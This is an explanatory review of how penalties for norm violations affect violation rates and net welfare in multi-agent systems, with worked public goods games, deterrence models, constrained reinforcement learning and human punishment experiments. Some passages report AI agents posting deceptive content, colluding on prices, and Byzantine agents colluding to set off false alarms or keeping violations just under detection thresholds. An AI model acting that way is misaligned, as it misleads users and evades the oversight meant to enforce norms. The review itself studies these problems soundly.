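# Penalties for norm violations and their cost to total welfare in multi-agent systems

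## Norms, penalties and the two quantities that can conflict

A multi-agent system is a set of agents (people, robots or computer programs) that act in a shared environment, where each agent's payoff depends partly on what the others do. Most such systems have norms, which are rules about acceptable conduct, such as a minimum contribution to a common fund or a maximum catch from a common lake. A penalty is a loss of payoff that someone imposes on an agent judged to have broken a norm. Penalties usually make violations rarer, but the punished agent loses payoff, the punisher often has to give some up, and cautious agents may avoid useful activity as well as violations. A penalty can therefore reduce violations and still lower the group's total payoff.

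In experiments with people, punishment can raise contributions while lowering group earnings. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports on 7,100 participants who played a contribution game under 360 combinations of rules, half of which let players pay to punish one another. In the first of two waves, allowing punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the available amount. But average normalized efficiency, which places group earnings on a scale from 0 for full defection to 1 for full cooperation, fell from 0.71 to 0.63. In some settings, punishment raised earnings substantially. Distinguishing these settings from those where it lowered earnings depends first on what one measures.

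### Norms and the agents under them

Norms matter most in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, give the example of a public park that fills with rubbish because each visitor saves effort by leaving theirs behind. Programs built on language models can have the same incentive to act selfishly. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, point to marketing agents that post misleading content because they compete for attention, and to pricing agents that settle on prices above the competitive level.

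*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions that everyone can see. In its simulated cafés and shops, an agent can take a forbidden step but then receives a red mark and loses reward, whereas a hard restriction would make the step impossible. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) defines a norm as a function that takes the state of the environment and every agent's actions and returns either "safe" or "violate". The violation rate is the share of actions classified as "violate", and compliance is the remaining share.

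Neither definition requires the norm to benefit the group. Li and colleagues chose arbitrary norms, such as which exit door to use, so that agents could not guess them from general knowledge. The 2017 study *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* tested whether punishment would enforce contributions in a group game where contributing was inefficient. When following a norm wastes resources, more compliance reduces welfare even if enforcement uses none.

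The effect of a penalty also depends on the agent that receives it. A learning agent adjusts its behavior to its reward, so a large enough penalty gives it a reason to stop violating the norm. A Byzantine agent may act arbitrarily, even against its own payoff, and need not respond to penalties at all. The Byzantine agents in Alqithami's threat model know the thresholds that trigger detection. They may collude to set off false alarms, or keep their violations just small enough to avoid detection.

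### A public goods game worked in full

The public goods game is the usual laboratory model of a social dilemma. In a common version, used by Pfattheicher and Keller, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four. Each token contributed therefore becomes 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it. Suppose the norm is to contribute everything.

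If all four comply, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20 and the total is 80. With one free-rider, the pot of 60 grows to 96 and pays 24 to each player. The free-rider also keeps his own 20, so he ends with 44 while the three contributors end with 24 each, for a total of 116. He gains 12 by breaking the norm and costs each of the others 8.

Now the players see what each of them gave and can spend tokens to punish one another. Each token spent removes three from the target. The three contributors spend 2 tokens each, which reduces the free-rider's holdings from 44 to 26. That is less than the 32 he would have had by contributing, so the punishment is enough to deter a player who expects it. But each contributor also drops from 24 to 22, and the total falls from 116 to 92. Nobody received the 24 lost tokens, of which the contributors spent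 6 and the free-rider lost 18.

Gross output is the total payoff that the agents produce before anyone subtracts penalties and enforcement costs. Here it is still 116. Net welfare is gross output minus harm, destroyed penalties and enforcement costs, summed over all agents, and here it is 92. (The free-rider's harm needs no separate entry in this game, because it already shows up as a smaller pot.)

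Whether the punishment raises total welfare depends on later rounds. If the free-rider contributes from then on, each round yields 128 instead of 116, so two rounds make up for the 24 tokens lost to punishment. The group recovers the loss sooner if the others would have stopped contributing without punishment, because the comparison is then with 80. In the best case, the free-rider believes the threat of punishment from the start, so everyone contributes, nobody pays a fine, and net welfare is 128. The worst case is a Byzantine free-rider, who never changes. If the contributors keep punishing him, the group earns 92 each round instead of the 116 it would earn by tolerating him.

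In Pfattheicher and Keller's study, 182 male students played six rounds and contributed on average about 78 of their 120 tokens. Each contributed token created a surplus of 0.6, for a gain of about 47 tokens per person. Participants also spent about 7 tokens each on punishing players who had given less than they had. Each token spent this way took three from the punished player, which removed about 22 more tokens per person. Punishment of low contributors alone therefore used up roughly three fifths of the gain from cooperation. The study had no comparison group without punishment, so we can't tell how much participants would have cooperated without it.

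Small differences in the rules change these totals. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, a 2024 study, also used four players, 20 tokens and a multiplier of 1.6, but each unit spent on punishment took away 10% of the target's earnings. Under that rule, spending six units to punish a free-rider with 44 would remove 26.4, and the group total would fall to 83.6 instead of 92.

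### What studies count

Suppose that without penalties two of the four players free-ride and the group produces 104 tokens. Once penalties are introduced, one of the two starts to contribute, while the other keeps free-riding and takes the punishment described above. The violation rate has halved, but whether the group is better off depends on how one counts the 18 tokens taken from the remaining free-rider.

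| Situation | Violation rate | Gross output | Net welfare if fines vanish | Net welfare if another player receives the fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two free-riders, no penalties | 50% | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| One free-rider, punished | 25% | 116 | 92 | 110 |
| Everyone contributes | 0% | 128 | 128 | 128 |

The penalties raised gross output. They lowered net welfare if the fines were lost and raised it if the fines were transferred to someone else, even though the players behaved identically in both cases. If a study reports "welfare" without explaining how it counts fines, readers therefore can't tell whether the penalties helped or hurt overall.

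Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, define welfare as the population's total payoff minus all costs of the incentives. In their models of populations that imitate successful strategies, institutional reward and punishment produced the same level of cooperation when they were equally efficient, but reward gave positive welfare over a much wider range of conditions. This is partly because a reward in these models adds to the recipient's payoff, while a fine reduces the offender's payoff and goes to no one. The result is good evidence about penalties that destroy payoff, but much weaker evidence about fines that someone collects and spends.

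In the simulation in Alqithami's paper, the welfare gain from preventing violations also depends on whether fines count as losses. In one task, agents request shares of a fixed capacity, and any agent that receives more than a set limit pays a fine of 0.2. With 50 agents trained by a standard reinforcement learning method, the violation rate was 0.754 and welfare was 2.449 per agent. A hard clamp that blocked excessive requests reduced executed violations to zero and raised welfare to 2.600. The gain of 0.151 equals the fines that the agents no longer paid (0.2 × 0.754). If those fines are counted as transfers, the clamp does not change welfare.

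The clamp also shows why it matters whether a study counts attempted or executed violations. Because the clamp blocks the forbidden action, executed violations are zero by construction, but agents may keep attempting the action as often as before. An observer needs the number of attempts to tell whether agents have learned the norm, or how they would behave if the clamp failed.

Violation rates also depend on what is counted. Alqithami reports a share of actions, Ye and Steinhardt the fraction of agents with at least one violation, and Li and colleagues the share of episodes in which the agent finished its task without a violation. An agent that breaks a norm on 1% of its steps, independently each time, has a violation rate of 1% per step but gets through only about 37% of 100-step episodes without a violation. The rates also depend on how violations are identified. Ye and Steinhardt used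 a language model, whose labels agreed with those of a more expensive judge for 81% to 89% of agents and tended to miss violations, so their rates are probably too low.

A measure of total welfare that counts only the agents' rewards can miss the harm a norm exists to prevent. In Ye and Steinhardt's social media simulation, agents compete for the votes of a fixed set of simulated users. A deceptive post mostly moves votes from one agent to another, so the agents' total stays about the same, but the users it misleads are worse off.

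Compliance figures can hide lost activity, because an agent that stands still breaks few rules. Li and colleagues guard against this by reporting task success separately from joint success, which requires a finished task and no violations. An agent that learned to stand still to avoid penalties could get through an episode without a violation, but it would score zero on both measures. A count of violations alone would rank it above an agent that did all of its work and broke one rule.

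Timing also matters because agents incur penalties while they are learning from them. In the worked game, the comparison is 92 against 116 in the round of punishment and 128 against 116 in each later round, so the totals over the first three rounds are equal. Li and colleagues let the language-model agents learn for 200 steps and then test them with their beliefs about the norm held fixed, which measures what they learned but excludes any losses during learning. Alsobay and colleagues add up earnings over every round, including the early ones in which players may still be working out what the others will punish. Both choices are sensible, but their results are not directly comparable.

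### When there is a trade-off and when there is none

Penalties can be judged by two measures, the violation rate and net welfare. An option is on the Pareto frontier if every available alternative that is better on one measure is worse on the other. If the only options are no penalties (half the players violate, net welfare 104) and penalties whose fines go to no one (a quarter violate, net welfare 92), both are on the frontier, and a designer has to decide whether the lower violation rate is worth losing 12 in welfare. If another player receives the fines, net welfare with penalties rises to 110. Penalties are then better on both measures and are the only option on the frontier, so the designer no longer faces a tradeoff.

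Theoretical models produce both patterns. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) calls punishment "productive" when it raises average payoff at equilibrium. In that model, this happens when punishment is efficient enough that the benefit of the extra cooperation outweighs the cost of punishing. When punishment is too weak or too costly, welfare stays flat or falls. Han and colleagues found a trade-off between cooperation and welfare. When an institution removed three units of payoff for each unit it spent, welfare was highest at about 80% cooperation, and heavier penalties increased cooperation further but reduced welfare. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) also finds, analytically, cases in which the scheme that maximizes cooperation, or the one that costs least, does not maximize welfare.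 *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) notes that stable states with similar cooperation can differ substantially in net welfare once the cost of maintaining cooperation is included.

The design of some environments rules out a conflict between reducing violations and increasing welfare. In Alqithami's resource task, the capacity is fixed, so a greedy request changes who gets the resource but not the total amount. Compliance therefore takes nothing from the group, and each avoided violation saves a fine, which is why the clamp had the fewest violations and the highest welfare. Li and colleagues instead designed every test episode so that the shortest route to the goal breaks the norm, and an agent must give up that route to comply.

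The result also depends on which quantities are compared. When Alqithami plots violations against inequality in how much each agent receives, a trade-off appears in the same task. With 50 agents, the paper's own enforcement system lowered the violation rate from 0.754 to 0.626 and slightly raised welfare, but the inequality index rose from 0.141 to 0.156.

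## How the size of a penalty affects violations and welfare

In the public goods game above, the free-rider gained 12 tokens by keeping his contribution, and the punishment then took 18 from him. Suppose the three contributors had spent one token each instead of two. The free-rider would have lost 9 and finished with 35, still more than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. If he cares only about his own tokens, he keeps free-riding, and the group loses 12 tokens a round to punishment (3 spent and 9 removed). Doubling the punishment makes free-riding unprofitable, and once he stops, the group no longer loses tokens to punishment.

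### The deterrence condition

In *Crime and Punishment* (first published in 1968), Becker (1974) assumes that a person breaks the law if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. An agent that cares only about its average payoff therefore commits a violation when g > pf, where g is the gain from the violation, p is the probability of a penalty, f is the size of the penalty, and pf is the expected fine. For example, if a violation is worth 3 and enforcers catch one in four, a fine of 10 fails to deter it because the expected fine is only 2.5. A fine of 16 deters it because the expected fine rises to 4.

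Such an agent responds only to the product pf, so an authority can inspect less and fine more without changing anyone's behaviour. Because inspections cost money, Becker concluded that the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders is to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, review the reasons why this policy is too extreme. A fine can't exceed what the offender owns, and rare, ruinous fines impose a risk that most people would pay to avoid. A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises average reward, so in principle it too responds only to pf. In practice, if enforcers catch one violation in a thousand, the agent has to commit about a thousand violations before it is first fined.

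Polinsky and Shavell show that if a fine merely moves money from one party to another, the best fine is h/p, where h is the harm to others and p is the probability of detection. The expected fine is then h, so an agent violates only when it gains more than the others lose. With a harm of 0.8 and a detection probability of one half, the fine should be 1.6. If imposing each fine costs the authority k, the best fine becomes h/p + k, because society also bears that cost when a violation is fined.

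Many penalties reduce total welfare instead of only transferring money. Becker measured this with a coefficient b, the total social cost of a penalty divided by its cost to the offender. He put b at about zero for fines and above 1 for prison, which hurts the prisoner and also requires guards and buildings. Peer punishment in the worked game also had a b above 1, at 4/3, because the free-rider lost 18 tokens while the group as a whole lost 24.

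### A model of fines that go to waste

Suppose that each agent in a large population has one chance to break a norm. The gains g from breaking it are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and each violation reduces other agents' welfare by h = 0.8. Let x be the expected fine and d the destroyed share, the fraction of each fine that nobody receives. Compliance yields 0, so welfare is measured relative to full compliance.

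Agents with gains above x violate, and they make up a share 1 - x of the population. Their gains run from x to 1 and average (1 + x)/2, so together they add (1 - x)(1 + x)/2 = (1 - x²)/2 per member of the population. The harm they do is h(1 - x). They pay x(1 - x) in fines, of which a fraction d disappears. Net welfare per agent is therefore

W = (1 - x²)/2 - h(1 - x) - d·x(1 - x).

When every fine goes to waste, d = 1, and the model gives these values:

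| Expected fine x | Violation rate | Violators' gains | Harm to others | Fines lost | Net welfare W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0 | -0.300 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.480 | 0.640 | 0.160 | -0.320 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.375 | 0.400 | 0.250 | -0.275 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.180 | 0.160 | 0.160 | -0.140 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The violation rate falls steadily as the expected fine x rises, but welfare falls at first too. Raising x from 0 to 0.01 deters 1% of the agents, which prevents 0.008 of harm. The other 99% still violate the norm and pay 0.01 each, for a total loss of 0.0099. Each further increase falls on fewer violators, and beyond x = 0.2 the harm prevented outweighs the extra fines. Welfare doesn't return to its starting level until x = 0.4.

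A small fine is therefore worse than none, and the best policy with d = 1 is to deter everyone. If the enforcers cannot raise the expected fine above 0.4, perhaps because they catch too few violators or the agents have too little to lose, the group does better by leaving violations unpunished. If penalties reduce total welfare by 4/3 per unit of fine, as peer punishment does in the worked game, the expected fine must exceed 0.64 to be better than no penalty.

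The amount of harm matters too. When d = 1, W is lowest somewhere in the middle or at one end, never highest there, so the best choice is always either no fine or complete deterrence. No fine gives 0.5 - h, and complete deterrence gives 0. For violations that do less than 0.5 of harm, the average gain in this population, the group should tolerate all of them. (If someone else receives the whole fine, the best expected fine is instead 0.8, equal to the harm.)

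These thresholds result from the uniform distribution of gains. If every agent gained exactly 0.6, any expected fine below 0.6 would be wasted because it would deter no one, while any expected fine above 0.6 would stop all violations, so no one would be fined. Real populations probably lie between these two cases, and a designer who knows where gains cluster can avoid many useless fines.

### When deterrence goes too far

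Complete deterrence also prevents violations whose gain exceeds their harm, which economists call over-deterrence. In the model, an agent that gains 0.9 from a violation does 0.8 of harm, so preventing the violation lowers total welfare by 0.1. The overall loss is small here because only a fifth of the agents gain more than 0.8, and their combined surplus is 0.02 per member of the population. If violations are less harmful or gains are larger, over-deterrence can be the main welfare loss from a strict norm. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025), for example, deals with planning agents that may have to break a traffic norm in an emergency to achieve an important goal.

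Over-deterrence can be the best available choice when penalties are costly. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, shows that the right punishment depends on both the damage from one more crime and how that crime changes the total cost of punishment. The right punishment may therefore be higher or lower than the damage. In the model with d = 1, it is higher, because an expected fine of 1 exceeds the harm of 0.8 but deters everyone, so nobody has to be punished.

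Exceptions to a penalty can improve welfare. Polinsky and Shavell compare strict liability, under which everyone who causes harm pays, with a fault rule that penalises only those whose gain was smaller than the harm. Under a fault rule in the model, agents with gains below 0.8 comply because they would otherwise pay, and the remaining fifth violate without penalty. Nobody pays a fine, and W is 0.02, higher than under any fine in the table. But the enforcer has to know each agent's gain, which is much harder to establish than the harm, and agents would have an incentive to exaggerate their gains.

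If every offence carries the same penalty, an agent that is going to violate anyway has no reason to choose the milder violation. Polinsky and Shavell therefore recommend that, other things being equal, penalties rise with harm, a principle known as marginal deterrence. This may require penalties for minor violations so low that more of those violations occur. In their tests of language-model agents, Ye and Steinhardt used only removal from the platform as a penalty. They left graded measures, such as temporary suspension or limits on how often an agent may act, to future work, so their results do not show whether a lighter penalty would have been enough.

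### Agents that have to learn the norm

The agents discussed so far know what the norm forbids and roughly how large the penalty is. A reinforcement learning agent has to learn both by trial and error, so it incurs penalties while it explores. If it can't tell which of its actions led to them, it may learn that doing very little is safest.

*NormGym*, a benchmark by Li and colleagues with arbitrary norms in simulated cafés and shops, sets the penalty so high that a reward-maximising agent that knows the norm never gains by breaking it. A newcomer joins a community of scripted agents, for a total of six to ten, and has to reach a target such as a seat or counter and then leave. The 50 hidden norms cover where agents may go, when they may move, how they queue and how they share seats or doors. The newcomer earns 10 points for each completed goal and loses 0.1 for each step, 5 for each collision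 and 20 for each violation. The environment detects every violation, and one violation cancels the reward for both goals.

Li and colleagues trained a DQN separately on each norm for a million steps, then removed the penalties and trained it again. A DQN is a standard reinforcement learning agent that estimates the long-run reward of each action. They tested the agents on 150 new episodes in the same café used for training, and repeated the comparison with a second type of neural network that processes the map as an image.

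| Agent and training | Task success | Joint success (task done, no violation) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic network, no penalties | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| Basic network, penalties | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Image network, no penalties | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Image network, penalties | 16.0% | 12.7% |

For the basic network, penalties reduced task success by almost nine tenths and increased the number of episodes without violations by two out of 150. The agents had largely stopped moving. With penalties, agents using either network waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they only waited.

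A rough calculation shows why an agent can do better by waiting than by heading for its goals. An agent that stands still for a whole 100-step test episode loses 10 points. If a trip to both goals takes 30 steps, it earns 17 points before penalties. One violation on the way reduces the total to -3, which is still better than waiting, but two reduce it to -23. One of the norms allows agents to move only on even-numbered turns. An agent that walked for 30 consecutive turns under that norm would break it 15 times and lose 300 points. Neither network had any joint success on the norms about when and how to move, or on those about queueing.

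Compliance did not require any of this lost activity, since a planning program that knew the norm completed every task without a violation. The norms were arbitrary, so preventing most of the violations avoided no harm that could offset the loss of completed tasks. In the terms of the fine model, h was close to zero and the penalty was very large. Li and colleagues built the benchmark to test learning, so it provides little evidence about whether such penalties would be worthwhile for norms that prevent real damage.

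The experiment can't separate the effects of the norm and collision penalties, because the authors removed both together. They also trained each agent only once per norm, so some of the small differences in joint success may be due to chance. The drop in task success is much too large to be chance, and it appeared with both networks. It also appeared in unfamiliar layouts, where the basic network's task success fell from 23.7% to 3.0% while joint success stayed at 2.0%.

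Li and colleagues added a reward during training for every step toward the goal, but this restored only part of the lost activity, and the agents learned little more about the norms. The basic network's task success rose from 10.7% to 39.0%, but its joint success reached only 8.7%. The image network's task success rose to 54.7%, while its joint success fell from 12.7% to 7.3%.

Language-model agents did better, especially when they were told the norm. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a joint success rate of 44.0% when it had to infer the norm from other agents' behaviour and the public red marks, and 90.7% under the same scoring when the researchers told it the norm. If an agent fails because it doesn't understand a rule, making the rule clearer is likely to help more than increasing the fine.

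### Penalties that carry information and change over time

In a simulation described in *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance* (2011), Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues distinguish punishment, which only lowers the violator's payoff, from a sanction, which also includes a message that the violator broke a norm and should comply in future. Agents met in pairs and chose whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, each received 3, and an agent that defected against a cooperator received 5. A penalty of 3 reduced that 5 to 2, which made cooperation the better choice. With this penalty, sanctions produced widespread cooperation, but punishment required a larger penalty to do the same.

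The authors also let the penalty change with behaviour. If the number of defectors failed to fall and was above a tolerated level, agents raised the penalty by 0.1. If the number fell or was already low, they reduced it by 0.1. The total penalty that agents imposed per time step, counting both how many there were and how large, changed as follows:

| Type of enforcement | Fixed penalty | Adaptive penalty |
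|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 24.4 | 10.9 |
| Sanction | 7.9 | 4.3 |

Adaptation thus cut the total by 55% for punishment and 46% for sanctions. (The paper's text gives 66% and 56%, which doesn't match its table.) With punishment, the whole saving came from fewer penalties, as their average size rose slightly, from 5 to 5.16. This happened because agents repeatedly lowered the penalty when defectors became rare, until defecting was advantageous again, and then had to raise it to drive the new defectors out. Cooperation was more stable under sanctions because agents that had come to regard the norm as important kept following it for a while after the penalty fell. Sanctions also maintained cooperation when 200 new free-riders joined the population, while 100 destroyed it under punishment alone.

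Sanctions had an advantage partly because the formula for how important an agent considers the norm gave a sanction three times the weight of a punishment. The authors set these weights using data from work with experimental economists, but the simulation can only show what follows if agents respond to disapproval in this way. A program that responds only to its reward would treat sanctions and punishments alike. The totals in the table also do not measure net welfare, because they leave out what the agents earned from the game.

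Penalties can be adjusted according to whether the system achieves its objectives, whereas lowering a penalty whenever violations become rare assumes that fewer violations are the goal. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019) take the first approach in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*. While the system runs, their program uses a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, to learn how obeying or breaking a norm relates to the system's objectives. It then revises the penalty using information about the agents' preferences. In a traffic simulator, this found suitable penalties faster than search methods without that information. *Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) explains that revision is needed because it is difficult to choose norms in advance that will work in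 every situation. Revising penalties according to the system's objectives has a clear advantage for welfare, since it can in principle reveal that a norm is not worth enforcing.

In recent work, agents learn when to punish. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), an agent plays a public goods game and a stag hunt, in which players do best by hunting large prey together but can each catch a hare alone. At first the agent often punishes defectors and opponents that act randomly, and leaves cooperators alone. It then punishes less if its opponents start to cooperate or if punishment has no effect on them. Its penalties are larger for worse defections, which provides the marginal deterrence that a uniform penalty lacks. Because the agent stops punishing opponents that never change, it avoids endless losses from punishing a Byzantine free-rider. But a patient opponent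 might learn to hold out until the punishment stops.

Alqithami's enforcement system for networks of agents sets the penalty more cautiously, based on the worst case. After an alarm, a supervisor penalises the agents responsible for a fixed number of steps. The guarantee on violations holds only if the total penalty over those steps exceeds the largest gain available. A penalty this large should deter every agent that responds to reward, including the few with the most to gain. Alqithami notes that a larger penalty per step also makes supervision more expensive and raises the risk of over-penalising honest agents whose behaviour is noisy.

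### Setting a limit and letting the penalty follow

Constrained reinforcement learning starts with an acceptable level of violations and lets an algorithm find the penalty that achieves it. Suppose each violation adds to a running cost. The designer sets a budget B for the expected total cost C, and the agent tries to maximise its expected reward R while keeping C within B. The most common technique, known as Lagrangian relaxation, puts a price λ on each unit of cost. The agent maximises

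R - λ(C - B),

and the algorithm regularly adjusts λ in proportion to C - B, without letting it fall below zero. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, λ grows when the agent exceeds the budget, and the agent then faces a stronger penalty for unsafe behaviour.

In the fine model, suppose the budget is a violation rate of 20%, and an algorithm raises the expected fine each round by a quarter of the excess over that rate. The fine rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.35 and 0.46, and eventually settles at 0.8. If the fines are wasted, welfare in the first two rounds after the start is lower than it would be without any penalty, and it ends at -0.14. Complete deterrence would give 0, so the target was a poor one for welfare, even though the algorithm met it exactly.

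In most constrained reinforcement learning, the penalty weight λ is a number in a single agent's training objective, not a sum that anyone pays, and researchers report reward and cost separately. If an operator charged the same amounts as real fines to many agents, it would have to count the payments when calculating total welfare, including those made while λ was still rising.

Getting λ to settle can be difficult. According to *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual penalty starts only after average cost has exceeded the budget, and can lag behind the agent's behaviour when cost estimates arrive late. Violations and the penalty can then rise and fall in response to each other, much like the cycle in Villatoro and colleagues' simulation. In tests reported in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*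 (2025), two common methods were sensitive to how fast λ changed, and a poorly chosen rate often led to unstable training or a bad balance between safety and reward. Giving each situation its own λ can make the swings larger, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because a change meant for one situation spreads to others.

Several remedies come from control engineering. One widely used method adjusts λ according to the current excess, its accumulated total and its trend, so the penalty can respond before a small excess becomes a large one. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and reports less oscillation during training, so far only in simulation.

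Violations can continue even when the penalty is stable. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for these methods, classifies an agent as safe if its cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25, so an agent can pass while incurring some cost in every episode. This is sensible for a norm whose occasional violation does little damage, but a norm against something irreversible would need a much lower limit or a hard restriction.

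Too large a penalty can greatly reduce an agent's reward. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed values of the penalty λ from 0.3 to 1,000 on simulated navigation and movement tasks, and capped λ at the largest tested value that left the agent with more than 75% of its unpenalised reward. In one driving task, even 0.3 reduced reward too much to meet this threshold. When λ could adapt instead, it peaked on average at a quarter to nearly half of the cap, usually within the first three episodes, and then slowly declined. A population that paid this penalty as a real fine would therefore lose the most early on, when the agents needed the strongest penalty.

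## Human experiments on costly punishment

Most experiments over the past 25 years have found that costly punishment, in which players pay to reduce someone else's payoff, raises contributions. Groups whose members punish one another tend to lose the most in the early rounds, and researchers still disagree about when punishment leaves groups better off.

### Higher contributions, but losses first

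Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested 112 students in Zurich in groups of four, with the worked game's 20 tokens and multiplier of 1.6. Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In some sessions, groups of "partners" stayed together, while in others the computer formed new groups of "strangers" every round. After seeing the contributions, a player could assign up to ten points to each of the others, and each point removed 10% of the target's earnings from that round. The first two points cost one token each, but later points cost more, and all ten cost 30 tokens in total.

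If all players cared only about money, and knew this about each other, nobody would pay to punish in the last round, so nobody would contribute in it either. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the start. The students behaved very differently:

| Groups | Average contribution, no punishment | Average contribution, punishment | Final round, no punishment | Final round, punishment |
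|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Players mostly punished those who gave less than the rest of the group, and punished larger shortfalls more heavily. Among partners, someone who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which removed about two thirds of that round's earnings. In 89% of the 125 cases where partners punished a player who had contributed less than their full endowment, that player gave more in the next round.

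Groups at first earned less with punishment than without it. Partners earned more with punishment from the fourth round onward, but strangers did so only in the last two rounds. In the final round, punishment raised earnings by roughly 20% for partners and 10% for strangers. The higher contributions alone would have raised them by about 41% and 29%, but the costs of punishment offset about half of that gain for partners and two thirds for strangers. Part of the late advantage arose because contributions without punishment kept falling.

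This timing matters for the dispute because a ten-round experiment includes the cost of making the threat credible but only some of the later benefit. Extra rounds help only if punishment becomes rarer. Gächter, Renner and Sefton argue for longer games in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008). *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment*, a review, also notes that in some studies punishment raised players' average profit over many rounds.

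### Why punishers may earn less

In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round, a player could cooperate, paying 1 so that the partner gained 2 (or 3, in another version), or defect, gaining 1 at the partner's expense. Some participants could also punish, paying 1 to make the partner lose 4. After each round, the pair had a 75% chance of playing another.

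The option to punish raised cooperation from 21% to 52% of decisions when the benefit of cooperation was 2, and from 43% to 60% when it was 3. Average payoffs did not change significantly in either version. Players who punished more often earned less, and the five highest earners in the version with the smaller benefit never punished. Successful players usually answered defection with defection.

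The payoffs help explain this. If the partner defects, defecting in return leaves both players with 0 for the round, while punishing leaves the punisher with -2 and the partner with -3. Punishing therefore leaves the pair 5 worse off than defecting. With the smaller benefit, mutual cooperation earns the pair 2 per round, and they can expect to play three more rounds, so restoring cooperation for all of those rounds would gain them only 6 compared with continued defection. Punishment would have to restore cooperation five times out of six to break even, and Dreber and colleagues found that it typically failed to do so.

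*When Punishment Pays* objects that pairs are a poor test of punishment. In a pair, a player can withhold cooperation from the defector alone. In a larger group, withholding a contribution hurts cooperators too, while punishment can target just the free-rider. In another two-player experiment, *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) found that defectors in pairs were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishment brought no additional benefit and sometimes provoked retaliation.

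Punishers' low earnings also don't show that punishment hurts the group. If one player pays to deter a free-rider and everyone benefits, the punisher may earn less than the other contributors even though total earnings rise. Punishing is then itself a public good, and players have an incentive to leave it to others. Average payoffs, which stayed about the same, are more relevant to net welfare.

Dreber and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that punishment usually lowered average payoffs or left them unchanged. They list a 2002 experiment by Fehr and Gächter as one in which contributions rose but payoffs fell. The one exception they list is an experiment by Nikiforakis and Normann, which examined how much a punisher must spend to impose a given loss.

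### The ratio of cost to impact

In the worked game, the others must take at least 12 tokens from the free-rider to cancel his gain. The total loss depends on how much each token spent on punishment takes away:

| Loss to target per token spent | Tokens spent to remove 12 | Total loss to the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 24 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 15 |

Raising the ratio from 1 to 2 saves the group 6 tokens, but raising it from 3 to 4 saves only 1. Even if punishment were free, the group would still lose the 12 tokens taken from the free-rider.

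Nikiforakis and Normann (2008) found that a ratio of 4 promoted cooperation more effectively than the other ratios they tested, which is why Dreber and colleagues used it. But in that review, Egas and Riedl (2008) is among the studies in which punishment lowered average payoffs. A favourable ratio makes a gain possible, but the outcome also depends on how much people punish.

Cheaper punishment can lead people to punish more. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* describes an experiment in which successive "generations" of participants could receive advice about punishing. When punishment was free, participants used it often throughout the experiment. When it cost one cent, punishment disappeared by the fourth generation in one series, then recovered. In the experiments in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, the most common strategy was never to punish, but 72% of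 the participants who followed it said they would have reduced someone's bonus if it had been free. More frequent punishment can therefore cancel the savings from making each punishment cheaper.

People who decide separately may also punish too much. Under Fehr and Gächter's rules, a free-rider among three full contributors earns 44. Three punishment points, one from each contributor, would reduce this to 30.8, below the 32 he would have earned by contributing. Partners gave the lowest contributors 6.8 points, more than twice as many. Players chose without knowing how much the others would punish, so part of the loss came from poor coordination.

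### Punishment of cooperators

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) examines antisocial punishment, which is punishment aimed at agents who cooperate. Alsobay and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the effectiveness of punishment varies substantially between populations and that its costs can exceed its benefits.

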